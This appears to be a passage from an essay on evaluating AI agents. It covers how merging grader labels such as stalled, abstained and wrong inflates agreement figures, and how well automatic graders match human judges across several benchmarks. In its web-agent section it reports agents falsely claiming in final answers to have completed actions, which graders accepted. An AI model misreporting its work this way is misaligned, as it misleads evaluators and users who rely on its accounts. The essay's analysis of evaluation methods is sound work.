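Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) added a measure with only two labels, solved and unsolved, in *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, a later version of their benchmark. They argue that users need the final answer and care less about how the agent reached it. The small model they trained as the grader was 88.3% accurate on answers labelled by two people. This is well above 74%, but the sample had only 77 answers, and the grader and its instructions had also changed, so dropping "unsure" may not explain the difference.

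The history of "unsure" is evidence against labels that describe the grader's doubt, especially if software converts that doubt into a pass or a fail. It is weaker evidence against "stalled" and "abstained", which describe what the agent did.

### HyperBrowseComp's yes-or-no rule

Aji and colleagues deal with ambiguity before grading. For each HyperBrowseComp question, a second annotator checks that the short reference answer is the only one that fits. If several books match the clues, for instance, the annotator may ask for an extra detail, such as that the book contains exactly 13 illustrations of cats. This detail doesn't help with the search but confirms the right book. Answers to such questions are rarely partly correct, so a yes-or-no verdict loses less information than it would for a long research report.

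An unreadable verdict counts as incorrect, so it can lower an agent's score but never raise it. Aji and colleagues also call for evaluators to report how many runs they attempted, scored, left unscored and retried, and how many failed permanently. Otherwise an agent that often crashes could look good because its accuracy covers only the runs that finished. Of the 93 OWL runs that failed, 51 had a step that timed out, 28 reached their limit on model calls, and 14 failed for other reasons.

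These counts give developers much of the information they would want from a "stalled" label while keeping the score simple, but they miss some stalls. If an agent finishes normally with a promise to open the next document, its run is scored and marked incorrect, just like a run with a false answer.

### Two yes-or-no questions

A compromise is to ask whether the agent answered and, separately, whether the answer is right. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) grade language models in a similar way in *AbstentionBench*, which combines 20 datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions. In one unanswerable question, the model is given a drug's dose per kilogram and must work out the dose for a dog without knowing its weight. One grader decides, yes or no, whether the response abstains. If the question is answerable and has a reference answer, another grader decides whether the response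 is correct. Unlike Aji and colleagues, Kirichenko and colleagues leave invalid correctness verdicts out of the accuracy figure.

Asking separate questions lets evaluators compare each of a grader's decisions with human judgments. Kirichenko and colleagues labelled 300 responses for abstention, used half to develop the grader and tested it on the rest, where it was 88% accurate. The annotators started with three labels (full, partial and no abstention) and discussed every response they disagreed on. Borderline cases remain with a yes-or-no question, but it keeps doubts about abstention separate from doubts about correctness.

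The wording of the grader's question determines how stalls are classified. If the question is "Did the agent abstain?", a promise to keep searching gets a "no", and the correctness grader then marks it incorrect, along with the wrong answers. If the question is "Did the agent give an answer?", the same response is counted as an abstention. An evaluator can separate all four outcomes by asking two yes-or-no questions about each response. The first is whether the agent gave an answer. If it did, the second is whether the answer is right. If it did not, the second is whether the agent said that it would not or could not answer. With two decisions, errors can accumulate. If each decision is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right for only about 90% of responses.

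Separate rates can show that a model that solves fewer problems also gives fewer wrong answers. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to abstain when a problem lacks necessary information, then tested whether the models could still solve complete problems. For one model, the share of correct answers fell from 91.8% to 86.8%, and the share of problems it answered fell from 100% to 92.4%. If both figures are shares of all the complete problems, as they appear to be, wrong answers also fell, from 8.2% to 5.6%, so the change was not simply a loss of ability.

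Gu and colleagues' training method also weakens the claim that a reward needs a pass-or-fail grader. Their grader labels each answer as abstained, correct or wrong. If the problem is missing information, the task part of the reward is 1 for abstaining and 0 for answering. If the problem is complete, it is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining. The reward is a single number, but it can't be calculated if the grader merges wrong answers with abstentions. After training, the same model abstained on 88.5% of the incomplete problems, up from 18.6%. Other parts of the training changed too, so the increase can't all be credited to the extra label.

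### Splitting a merged record

Evaluators who merge labels can still separate them later if they have kept the agents' responses. Supporters of more labels object that merging is irreversible, and readers of a report that gives only pass rates indeed cannot tell that agent A from the previous part gave 60 wrong answers and agent B only ten. But evaluators can recover this difference by grading the saved responses again, without running the agents again. Aji and colleagues regraded responses this way in their check for favouritism, and the same approach would work with a new set of labels. One of their configurations took 75 hours and 929 million tokens to work through the 423 questions, whereas regrading takes one short call per response. Pagadala and colleagues also divided their merged "abstains or invalid" label afterwards.

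A pass-or-fail record can contain more than the verdict. HyperBrowseComp's grader writes "None" when an answer is missing, so an evaluator can separate missing answers from wrong ones without regrading. To separate stalls from abstentions, the evaluator would have to look at the responses again.

This defence of merging depends on evaluators saving the responses and, if others are to check them, publishing them. People would also have to check a sample of the new labels, because a grader that agrees well with humans on "correct" may still be poor at recognising a stall. Grading again cannot recover behaviour that the test prevented. For instance, HyperBrowseComp demands a final answer at the step limit, which can turn a stall into a guess. The saved run would show that the agent reached the limit, but not whether it would otherwise have stalled or abstained.

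## Why merging labels raises agreement, and what the rise shows

Graders usually agree with people more often after an evaluator merges labels, as happened when ResearchRubrics dropped partial credit. At least part of the rise is arithmetic and would appear even if the grader and the people had judged every answer as before, so the rise doesn't by itself show that pass-or-fail grading is more reliable. How useful the higher figure is depends on which disagreements have disappeared and what the evaluator wants to report.

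### Why raw agreement cannot fall

Suppose a person and a grader have labelled the same runs, and an evaluator then replaces "stalled" and "abstained" with "no answer" in both sets of labels. For any single run, there are three possibilities:

- The two labels already matched. They still match, because the evaluator changes identical labels in the same way.
- One label was "stalled" and the other "abstained". Both are now "no answer", so a disagreement has become a match.
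- The labels differed in some other way, such as "wrong" and "stalled". They still differ.

A match can never become a disagreement, so raw agreement either rises or stays the same:

new agreement = old agreement + share of runs whose two labels differed inside the merged group

The same reasoning works for any number of labels and any way of grouping them. Merging all the labels into one gives 100% agreement, even for a grader that picks labels at random. The proof assumes that the evaluator compares the same runs before and after merging, and merges the grader's labels and the human labels in the same way. If the evaluator also drops some runs, agreement can fall.

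### A grader checked on 200 runs

In this made-up example, a person and a grader have each given 200 runs one of the four labels.

| | Grader: correct | Grader: wrong | Grader: stalled | Grader: abstained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: correct | 76 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Human: wrong | 4 | 48 | 3 | 5 | 60 |
| Human: stalled | 0 | 4 | 18 | 8 | 30 |
| Human: abstained | 0 | 2 | 6 | 22 | 30 |
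| Total | 80 | 58 | 27 | 35 | 200 |

The labels match on 164 runs (82%) and differ on 36. The next table shows the same 200 pairs of labels under several merges.

| Labels after merging | Disagreements | Raw agreement | Kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four kept | 36 | 82% | 0.745 | 0.768 |
| Correct / wrong / stalled or abstained | 22 | 89% | 0.833 | 0.883 |
| Correct / wrong or stalled / abstained | 29 | 85.5% | 0.767 | 0.820 |
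| Correct or wrong / stalled / abstained | 28 | 86% | 0.702 | 0.753 |
| Correct / everything else | 8 | 96% | 0.917 | 0.958 |
| Correct or abstained / wrong or stalled | 29 | 85.5% | 0.706 | 0.853 |

Merging every label except "correct" into "fail" raises agreement to 96%, because 28 of the 36 disagreements were about which kind of failure had occurred. The grader is no better than before at telling a stall from an abstention, but the evaluator no longer checks whether it can.

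We can learn almost nothing from the 96% about how well the grader separates the three failures. The person and the grader both chose one of the three failure labels for 116 runs. Four-way agreement would have been 38% if the grader had picked a different failure label from the person on all 116, 66% if it had called them all "wrong", and 96% if it had matched the person every time. Agreement on "correct" against everything else would have been 96% in all three cases.

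The last row of the table also uses pass-or-fail grading, but counts abstentions as passes, as ToolEval sometimes did. Agreement falls to 85.5%, more than ten percentage points lower than with the usual pass-or-fail rule. A report of how often a grader agrees with people on pass or fail is therefore incomplete without an explanation of how abstentions were counted.

### Why kappa can fall

Merging labels doesn't always raise kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. Here, merging "correct" and "wrong" removes eight disagreements, but kappa drops from 0.745 to 0.702 because raters with fewer labels to choose from match more often by chance. Chance agreement grows from 29% to 53%.

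The definition of kappa can be rearranged to show when this happens:

1 − kappa = (1 − observed agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The right-hand side is the actual rate of disagreement divided by the rate that chance would produce. For the four-label table it is 0.18 / 0.7065, or 0.255. Merging two labels removes some disagreement from the top of this fraction and some from the bottom. The fraction shrinks, and kappa rises, only if the pair's own ratio of actual to chance disagreement is above 0.255. Schouten published this condition in 1986, and Warrens restates it as follows for labels i and j:

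(p<sub>ij</sub> + p<sub>ji</sub>) / (p<sub>i+</sub> p<sub>+j</sub> + p<sub>j+</sub> p<sub>+i</sub>) > (1 − p<sub>o</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>ij</sub> is the share of items that the first rater labelled i and the second labelled j. The first rater gave label i to a share p<sub>i+</sub> of all items, and the second gave it to a share p<sub>+i</sub>. Observed agreement is p<sub>o</sub>, and chance agreement is p<sub>e</sub>.

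In the example, the person and the grader split between "stalled" and "abstained" on 14 runs, or 7%. Chance would produce 0.15 × 0.175 + 0.15 × 0.135 = 4.65%. The ratio is 1.51, which is above 0.255, so merging the two labels raises kappa. They split between "correct" and "wrong" on 4% of runs, but both labels are common, so chance would produce 23.6%. The ratio is 0.17, so merging these labels lowers kappa, because it discards a distinction that the grader was making well.

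Warrens used this condition to prove that in any nontrivial table with at least three labels, merging some pair raises kappa and merging another lowers it. The overall ratio (0.255 in the example) is a weighted average of the pairs' ratios, so unless those are all equal, some are above it and others below. If they are all equal, as when the raters agree perfectly, merging a pair leaves kappa unchanged.

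In Warrens's example of parents describing their eldest child, merging the first two descriptions raises raw agreement from 70% to 82% but lowers kappa from 0.492 to 0.308. Merging the last two instead raises kappa to 0.560.

Merging the pair of labels with the most disagreements can lower kappa. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) compares a language model's verdicts with a person's on 521 fields of bibliographic entries. The three possible verdicts are abbreviated F, P and S. Agreement was 80.4%, with a kappa of 0.67. F and P account for 45 of the 102 disagreements, more than any other pair. But merging them would lower kappa to 0.64, because both are common, so many matches on the merged label would be expected by chance. Merging F and S, which account for 29 disagreements, would raise kappa to 0.72.

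Other measures have similar problems. Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S, an alternative to kappa, assumes that guessing would produce each label equally often. *The effect of combining categories on Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S* (2012) proves that there is always a merge that raises S. Macro F1 can also fall, as it does in the example when "correct" and "wrong" become one label. The grader handles both well, and they made up half of the average before the merge but make up a third after it, so the two labels that the grader handles badly carry more weight.

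### What merging did in published checks

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, report a case in which nearly all the disagreements disappeared. They gave models a prompt that quoted a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly. Some models answered the quoted question first. The researchers then replaced the instruction in the quoted question with another, such as translating the passage into French. Grok 4.6, a language model, labelled each reply as carrying out the new instruction, answering the quoted question, giving a forecast or doing none of these.

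Three people labelled 100 replies without seeing Grok's labels. Grok differed from their majority on six replies when all four labels were compared, and on one when the labels were merged into whether or not the reply carried out the instruction. The merged agreement, 99 out of 100, is the relevant figure for the rate at which models followed the new instruction. But Guo, Zhang and colleagues also used Grok's labels to report that three Qwen models answered the quoted question in at least 31 of 32 cases, and switched to forecasts in all 32 when its instruction was deleted. That result depends on a distinction the merge removes, so the relevant agreement is 94 out of 100. The switch is far too large for a 6% error rate to explain, and two other language models gave the same labels.

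*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) presents a harder case: prompts that look safe after a few replies but produce an unsafe one if a model answers many more times. A language model labelled the replies, and one of the two researchers scored 200 of them blind on a scale where 0 and 0.5 count as failures and 1 does not. The table shows the scores after the researchers converted the automatic labels to the same scale.

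| | Human: 0 | Human: 0.5 | Human: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: 0 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Grader: 0.5 | 57 | 3 | 17 |
| Grader: 1 | 15 | 4 | 81 |

The grader and the person gave the same score on 49% of replies, with a kappa of 0.24. Merging 0 and 0.5 into a single "failure" label raises agreement to 79% and kappa to 0.58. In 57 of the 60 disagreements this removes, the grader gave 0.5 and the person gave 0, so the two scores differed only in how severe the failure was. The grader had labeled these 57 replies "non-refusal", and Broadwater and Broadwater found that this label did not correspond to the middle score. Merging is reasonable for a study that counts failures, but the higher agreement does not support the grader's severity scores.

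Merging 0.5 with 0 also leaves 42 disagreements about whether there was a failure, including 21 in which one side gave 0 and the other gave 1. Merging 0.5 with 1 instead, so that only 0 counts as a failure, would give 59.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.09. That is almost no agreement beyond chance, compared with moderate agreement under the first merge.

Broadwater and Broadwater's own pass-or-fail rule gives slightly different figures, 80.0% and 0.598, because it does not count gibberish as a failure. The grader had labelled ten replies as gibberish, and the person had given six of them the top score. Counting all ten as "no failure" adds six matches and removes four. Agreement therefore rises, but the grader detects 76.0% of the failures that the person found, down from 80.2%.

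Merging labels did not raise agreement in *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026). The agents in that study extract values from the datasheets of electronic components. A program with fixed rules examines the log of their tool calls and assigns causes to errors, such as choosing the wrong tool or skipping a check. A person reviewed 30 logs without seeing the program's output, labelling 27 and abstaining on three. The program matched the person on 24 of the 27. When Ye and Lin merged all the causes into "problem", it still matched on 24, because in all three disagreements the program had found no problem where the person had found one.

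The program agreed with the person on 89% of the logs but caught only three of the six problem cases. A program that labeled every log clean would have matched the person on 21 of 27, or 78%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.61. Merging labels can remove disagreements about the kind of failure, but a failure the grader missed still counts as a disagreement as long as "clean" remains a separate label. With only six problem cases, Ye and Lin treat the program's output as a rough guide.

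*Thinking Inertia* (2026) shows a similar pattern in a much larger set. Two language models labelled 572,645 outputs. They agreed on 96.92% when using five labels and on 97.30% when the only distinction was whether the output contained explicit reasoning, so only about an eighth of the disagreements disappeared. In a case like this, an evaluator gains little reliability by giving up the detailed labels.

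In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), language models classified the failures of systems that store facts for an agent. The models showed fair to substantial agreement on whether a failure was "drift", one of the study's categories. On which mechanism had caused the drift, kappa was between 0.00 and 0.09, so they agreed little more than they would have by chance. Reporting only the first result would hide how unreliable the explanations were. Even on the merged label, drift, two human annotators agreed with the automatic grader in only 58.3% and 41.7% of cases.

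### Merging old labels and asking a new question

An evaluator can get pass-or-fail verdicts by merging detailed labels afterwards or by asking the grader a yes-or-no question from the start. The proof covers only merging, because asking a different question can change the grader's judgments. If a grader has called an answer "partly correct", merging makes it "not correct", but the same grader might have passed the answer if asked simply whether it was good enough. Human graders might also change which answers they pass, though not necessarily in the same way. Agreement could therefore be higher or lower than after a merge.

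In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade students' short answers to science questions with schemes of two, three and five labels. Going from two labels to five, accuracy against the expert labels fell from 76% to 57%, and kappa fell from 0.51 to 0.34. They conclude that language models handle yes-or-no grading well and struggle with finer distinctions. But two-label scores would tend to be higher even if the model's judgments were equally good under both schemes. Merging the five-label verdicts into two and comparing their accuracy with 76% would separate the two effects, but the researchers do not report the merged accuracy.

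Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, made this comparison for a different task. They asked seven models to name the emotion in 36,308 Reddit comments, using either 28 labels or four broad ones (positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral). For the six larger models, macro F1 was between 0.225 and 0.289 with 28 labels and between 0.351 and 0.433 with four. When the researchers sorted the 28-label answers into the four groups afterwards, five of these six models did at least as well as when asked the broad question directly, so the higher scores with four labels need not mean that the broad question was easier.

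If grading works the same way, an evaluator can ask for detailed labels, merge them later, and keep the details with little loss in agreement. Naming emotions is a different task from grading an agent's answer, so evaluators should test this on their own grader. They can label a sample of runs by hand, run the grader once asking for detailed labels and once asking for pass or fail, and compare the merged and direct verdicts with the hand labels.

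### Choosing a merge after seeing the results

Since some merge nearly always raises kappa, an evaluator who tries several and reports the best can make a grader look better than it is. The 200-run example allows 13 merges that leave at least two labels, and their kappas range from 0.57 to 0.92. Warrens gives a more extreme example, a table that sorts 3,500 British fathers and their sons into five categories of occupational status. Three successive merges raise its kappa from 0.182 to 0.406, while a different series of three lowers it to −0.282.

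A small sample makes the problem worse, because the best merge may come out ahead because of a few unusual items. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that choosing the best score threshold and reporting its performance on the same small set gives optimistic estimates. A threshold that turns a score into pass or fail is a kind of merge, so the same warning applies. Evaluators should decide how to merge labels before comparing them, or choose the merge on one sample and report agreement on another. They should also keep each rater's original labels so that others can recalculate the figures.

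Warrens adds that higher reliability does not make a scale more meaningful. If merging two labels raises kappa, people or graders may well be confusing them, and the evaluator could define them better. In the 200-run example, a clearer rule for replies that trail off without an answer might resolve many of the 14 disagreements between "stalled" and "abstained", while merging the labels would only remove those disagreements from the count.

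When labels have a natural order, partial credit is an alternative to merging them. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compares graders' scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 with a program's scores and subtracts the size of the difference from 1, so a grader that gives 0.5 instead of 1 gets half credit. This distinguishes near misses from complete reversals, but it rewards hedging, because a grader that always answers 0.5 scores at least 50%.

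### Matching the agreement figure to the claim

Merging labels is legitimate if the published result merges them in the same way. An evaluator who reports only accuracy can cite the 96% from the example, because confusing a stall with an abstention cannot change the number of correct answers. If the score penalises wrong answers and treats stalls and abstentions alike, the relevant figure is 89%. If it penalises stalls as heavily as wrong answers but does not penalise abstentions, the figure is 85.5%, with a kappa of 0.767. Citing 96% for either of those scores would overstate how well the grader had been checked.

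Merging is also reasonable if people cannot make the distinction either, provided that the conclusions don't depend on it. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a language model grader and a human expert labelled what happened to a model's claim after a user disputed it. Their kappa was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between two human experts, so replacing the grader with a person would probably not have helped. Much of the disagreement was about how far the claim had been revised, and merging "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced" raised kappa to 0.67. But the merged labels can't show how often models softened a claim while keeping its substance, which may be what a reader wants to know.

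A report that uses the detailed labels should give agreement for each decision separately. Moon did this when comparing two language model graders on about 3,300 replies. The graders agreed on whether a reply was an abstention 97.5% of the time. Among the replies that both treated as attempts to answer, they agreed on correctness for 98.2%. A single merged figure would not show how much of the disagreement came from each decision.

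The same approach shows where the grader in the 200-run example is weak:

| Decision | Runs compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent give an answer? | 200 | 93% |
| If both say yes, is the answer correct? | 132 | 94% |
| If both say no, did the agent stall or abstain? | 54 | 74% |

Kappa is only 0.48 on the last decision, which matters to a developer who wants to rerun the stalled tasks with a higher step limit. The grader labelled 27 runs "stalled", but the person disagreed on nine of them. The grader also missed 12 of the 30 runs that the person considered stalled.

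## The case for trusting a grader that agrees with people

After choosing the labels and measuring agreement on them, an evaluator must decide how much agreement is enough for the grader to work alone. Demanding 100% would be unreasonable, because people who grade the same answers also disagree with one another. Supporters of automatic grading therefore compare how often the grader agrees with people to how often people agree with each other. If the two rates are about the same, they argue, replacing a person with the grader should do no more harm than replacing that person with a colleague.

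Automatic graders can save a great deal of human time. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared documents, spreadsheets and other work by AI models with human experts' work on the same tasks. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the main results used nine comparisons per model for each of 220 tasks. That is about 2,000 hours per model, or a year's full-time work for one person.

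### Human agreement as a ceiling

Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) compare how often a grader agrees with people and how often people agree with each other in *MKA*, a Google DeepMind benchmark. For each criterion the work must meet, they pair every person's verdict with every verdict from the grader and calculate the share of pairs that match. They then do the same for pairs of people. Researchers often call this second figure the human ceiling.

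A grader can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other. Suppose three experts judge 100 criteria, all agree on 70 and split two to one on the other 30. On each split criterion, only one of the three pairs of experts agrees, so the experts agree with each other 70 + 10 = 80% of the time. A grader that always gave the majority's judgment would match two of the three experts on each split criterion, so its agreement with them would be 70 + 20 = 90%.

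The same example shows a weakness in the argument. The grader could side with the majority on all the split criteria but contradict all three experts on ten of the unanimous ones. Its agreement with the experts would then be 60 + 20 = 80%, the same as the experts' agreement with each other. But it would have made ten mistakes that none of the experts made, so replacing an expert with this grader would not be like replacing one expert with another. An evaluator can check for this by calculating agreement separately for the criteria on which the experts were unanimous.

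### Checklists with definite answers

The highest agreement figures come from benchmarks that break the grading into small factual checks. MKA has 200 professional tasks in which an agent reads files such as blueprints, radiographs and maps, and usually produces a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Its grader is also an agent, and can look at rendered pages and run code to inspect the files. It marks each criterion as pass or fail. The criteria state the expected value or property, so the grader doesn't have to solve the task.

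Singh and colleagues tested this grader on 50 tasks, using one piece of work per task. Three experts in the field graded each piece independently, without knowing which model had made it. The grader agreed with the experts on 96.2% of judgements, with a kappa of 0.91, and the experts agreed with one another on 99.8%. The sample was somewhat harder than the full benchmark because the researchers kept only the more important criteria and removed some redundant checks that the work had passed. They warn that the result may not apply exactly to minor formatting checks.

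The grader disagrees with an expert on 3.8% of judgements, while two experts disagree with each other on only 0.2%, a 19-fold difference. The grader is therefore not interchangeable with an expert, although Singh and colleagues describe the same result as 96.4% of the human ceiling. Since the experts were almost unanimous, disagreement among them can't explain the grader's errors.

The better argument for using the grader is that its errors are rare and have little effect on the final scores. It differed from the majority of experts on about one criterion in 26. Some of these errors were too lenient and others too strict, so they partly cancelled out, and the pass rate was 69.1% from the experts and 69.9% from the grader. The limited number of tasks alone gives the models' overall scores on MKA margins of error of more than two points. For a benchmark average, a better grader would therefore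 remove only a small part of the uncertainty, provided that the current one treats all the models alike.

Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026) report a similar figure in *Continual Learning Exam*. Their benchmark uses 120 series of five linked work assignments to test whether agents learn from experience. Human annotators independently labelled 732 checklist items for 60 submissions from 12 of these series, then settled their disagreements. The benchmark's grader matched the settled labels on all but 23 items, an agreement rate of 96.86%.

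In a separate test, the grader judged 556 items three times, starting from scratch each time, and gave 553 of them the same label in all three runs. This consistency is useful, but it doesn't make a grader accurate. If a grader's labels almost never change, most of its mistakes will recur on every run, so a majority vote over repeated runs won't remove them.

Using a different grader might help more. Zhao and colleagues also compared the human labels with two graders built on other models. The Claude Opus 5 grader differed from the human labels on 20 items, and the GPT-5.6-Sol grader on 33. Because each item has only two possible labels, we can calculate from the published agreement rates how many errors two graders shared. The benchmark's own grader shared only two of its 23 errors with the GPT grader, but nine with the Claude grader. If errors fell on items at random, it would share fewer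 than one with the Claude grader on average. Evidently, either some items are hard for both models or their human labels are wrong.

A grader's agreement rate on individual items can also overstate the accuracy of the benchmark's published score. In the *Continual Learning Exam*, an agent completes an assignment only if it satisfies every item on a checklist, which has 27 items on average. Suppose the grader wrongly failed 2.1% of satisfied items, as MKA's grader did, and its errors were independent. It would then pass a flawless submission with 27 items only 0.979<sup>27</sup> = 56% of the time. Errors probably cluster in real submissions, which would make the loss smaller, but measuring it would require checking whole assignments. The 60 submissions in the human check averaged only 12 items each, so even checking the grader's results for those whole assignments might overstate its accuracy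 on the full benchmark. MKA avoids this problem by giving credit for each criterion. Singh and colleagues chose not to report how often agents satisfied every criterion, partly because a single grading error could change the result for a whole task.

### Open-ended answers

Graders tend to agree with people less when they have to judge whether an answer is sensible. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) found this within a single benchmark, *STALE*, which tests whether an AI assistant notices that something it remembers about a user is out of date. In one example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The assistant then gets three kinds of question: whether the user still cycles to work, a request that wrongly assumes so, and an open request such as planning next week's commute. The grader receives the old situation, the new one and an explanation of why they conflict.

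Chao and colleagues labelled 240 responses from two models by hand. The grader agreed with their labels on 95.83% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.915. It passed only two of the 133 responses that people labelled incorrect, but failed eight of the 107 that they labelled correct, so it slightly underestimates the models. Seven of those eight were answers to open requests, where a good plan may allow for the broken leg without mentioning it. Agreement was 98.75% on the direct questions and 91.25% on the open requests.

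The judgements in GDPval were harder still, because experts had to decide which of two pieces of work was better and considered style, layout and relevance as well as accuracy. They agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a grader to make the same comparisons, and it agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

This is much lower than the agreement on MKA, but GDPval comes closer to meeting the condition in the original argument. Its grader disagrees with an expert in 34% of comparisons, and another expert disagrees in 29%. If human disagreement were the only standard, GDPval's grader would be a better substitute for an expert than MKA's.

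That conclusion would be misleading, because a coin toss would match an expert's choice about half the time if ties are ignored. Experts beat that rate by 21 points and the grader beats it by 16, so the grader reaches only about three quarters of the experts' agreement above chance. When experts often disagree with each other, a grader can also miss much of what matters and still come close to their rate of agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and do not consider the grader a full substitute.

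The 66% figure also leaves out 12 of the 220 tasks, those least suited to the grader. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded them because, for instance, grading them required internet access or software that the grader could not run. Missing fonts also made some documents render differently for the grader than they would for a person. This could affect comparisons between models, because experts often favoured Claude Opus 4.1 for its formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy. Averaging over hundreds of comparisons reduces random errors, but it would not correct a consistent tendency to overlook good design.

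### New agents and longer runs

An evaluator who trusts a grader also assumes that it will agree with people on work that nobody has checked. The human check for *STALE* covered two models, but the benchmark was used on about 15 systems. Singh and colleagues' human check covered only MKA, but they also used MKA's grader on GDPval tasks to test whether an agent did worse without a tool for viewing images. The risk in that experiment was small, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient with an agent should affect its scores with and without the tool about equally. The risk is greater when comparing different agents, because the grader may be stricter with one than with another.

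Graders for web-browsing agents provide the clearest test of this assumption. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced an agent that uses real websites, and a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 sites. Its grader, based on the model GPT-4V, used the task, the agent's answer and screenshots from the run to decide whether the agent had succeeded. The grader agreed with people 85.3% of the time, and He and colleagues concluded that it could serve as a reliable evaluator for online agents. Developers of other web agents then adopted the benchmark, and some reported success rates close to 90%.

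The check had covered runs by He and colleagues' own agent, which could take at most 15 steps. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested the grading method on newer agents and 300 new tasks on 136 websites. At least two people labelled every run, and a third settled any conflicts. The researchers also built their own grader, WebJudge, which lists the task's requirements, picks out the screenshots relevant to them, and then decides whether the agent succeeded. The table gives each grader's agreement with the human labels. The graders ran on GPT-4o and o4-mini. WebVoyager's method could not grade SeeAct because that agent gives no final answer.

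| Agent | Success rate according to people | WebVoyager's grader (GPT-4o) | WebVoyager's grader (o4-mini) | WebJudge (o4-mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 30.7% | – | – | 85.3% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.3% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 71.3% | 79.0% | 89.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 74.0% | 81.7% | 87.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 72.0% | 74.3% | 82.3% |
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% | 76.7% | 78.3% | 83.7% |
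| Average agreement | | 73.9% | 78.7% | 85.7% |

With GPT-4o, WebVoyager's grader averaged 73.9% agreement with people, more than 11 points below the original figure. For Browser Use, it did barely better than a grader that failed every run, which would have agreed with people 70% of the time. The tasks, the agents and the underlying model had all changed, so the drop can't be attributed to a single cause. But Xue and colleagues identified two problems. Agents often claimed in their final answers to have done things they hadn't, and the grader accepted these claims. Long runs also produced more screenshots than the grader could handle. Operator's runs often contained over 100, and agreement fell as runs got longer. A check on runs of up to 15 steps could hardly have revealed this problem with long runs.

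The fall in agreement explains only part of the gap between the success rates near 90% on WebVoyager and the results in the table, because the WebVoyager tasks were also easier. A simple program that ran a Google search and opened a result solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a sample of the new tasks.

Supporters of automatic grading can reply that the failure was specific to one grader and that a better grader fixed it, and the table supports them. Replacing GPT-4o with o4-mini raised the average agreement of WebVoyager's grader by about five points, and switching from its method to WebJudge added another seven. WebJudge's agreement on Operator's runs remained fairly high even at 80 steps. Xue and colleagues also trained a small model to pick the screenshots, using runs by three of the six agents. This raised average agreement to 87.0%, and the gain was at least as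 large for the three agents whose runs were not used in training.

Even so, WebJudge agreed with people least often on the two most capable agents. With o4-mini, it gave Claude Computer Use 3.7 a success rate of 47.3%, nine points below the human figure, but its estimate for SeeAct was within a point of the human one. An evaluator who relied on it would have correctly ranked the two best agents above the rest, but underestimated how far Claude Computer Use 3.7 was ahead. The 85.7% measures agreement with the settled human labels, so it can't be compared directly with the rate at which one person agrees with another.

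Xue and colleagues then tried WebJudge on AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 runs from five other benchmarks. With o4-mini, 82.0% of the runs it passed were real successes, compared with 69.8% for the best earlier language model grader. But it was now much too strict. On three of the benchmarks, its estimates of agents' success rates were off by 10.5 points on average. For one agent, based on Claude 3.7, it estimated a success rate of 33.3% on a benchmark where people had found 55.1%. The GPT-4o version was off by 5.9 points on average.

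On the original 300 tasks, the order was the opposite, with average errors of 3.8 points for o4-mini and 7.8 for GPT-4o. An evaluator who used those results to choose a version of WebJudge for the other benchmarks would have picked the one with the larger error there. A high agreement rate is therefore evidence about a grader on particular agents and tasks. A better design can help a grader work on a wider range of them, but evaluators still need to check it again on new ones.

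Graders that work from detailed checklists may transfer better than web graders. MKA's grader, for example, checks the finished work for stated values, so it should matter less if a new agent takes a longer or unfamiliar route. Neither MKA nor the *Continual Learning Exam* has tested this the way WebVoyager's grader was tested, by having people label the work of several later agents on new tasks.

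A new check of a grader against people can be fairly small if it only needs to catch a large drop in agreement. If the grader agrees with people on 85 of 100 newly labelled runs, the margin of error is about seven points in either direction. A check of that size would be enough to notice a fall from 85% to 74%, but not one of two or three points. Narrowing the margin to three points would take about 540 labelled runs, more than the 300 that Xue and colleagues had people label for each agent.

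## What an overall agreement rate conceals

An agreement rate reflects how often a grader makes mistakes, but not whether it wrongly passes runs or wrongly fails them. Each failed run that the grader passes raises the agent's published score, and each successful run that it rejects lowers the score. Two graders can therefore agree with people equally often and still report very different success rates. Agreement also depends on how common each label is in the checked sample, so the same grader can have a high agreement rate on one set of runs and a low one on another.

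### When one label is rare

The agents in *MM-ToolSandBox* talk to a user simulated by a language model. One grader decides whether the agent did its job, and a second decides whether the simulated user behaved plausibly. The second grader agreed with a human annotator on 77 of 100 runs, but its kappa was only 0.142.

| | Grader: pass | Grader: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: pass | 73 | 17 | 90 |
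| Human: fail | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 79 | 21 | 100 |

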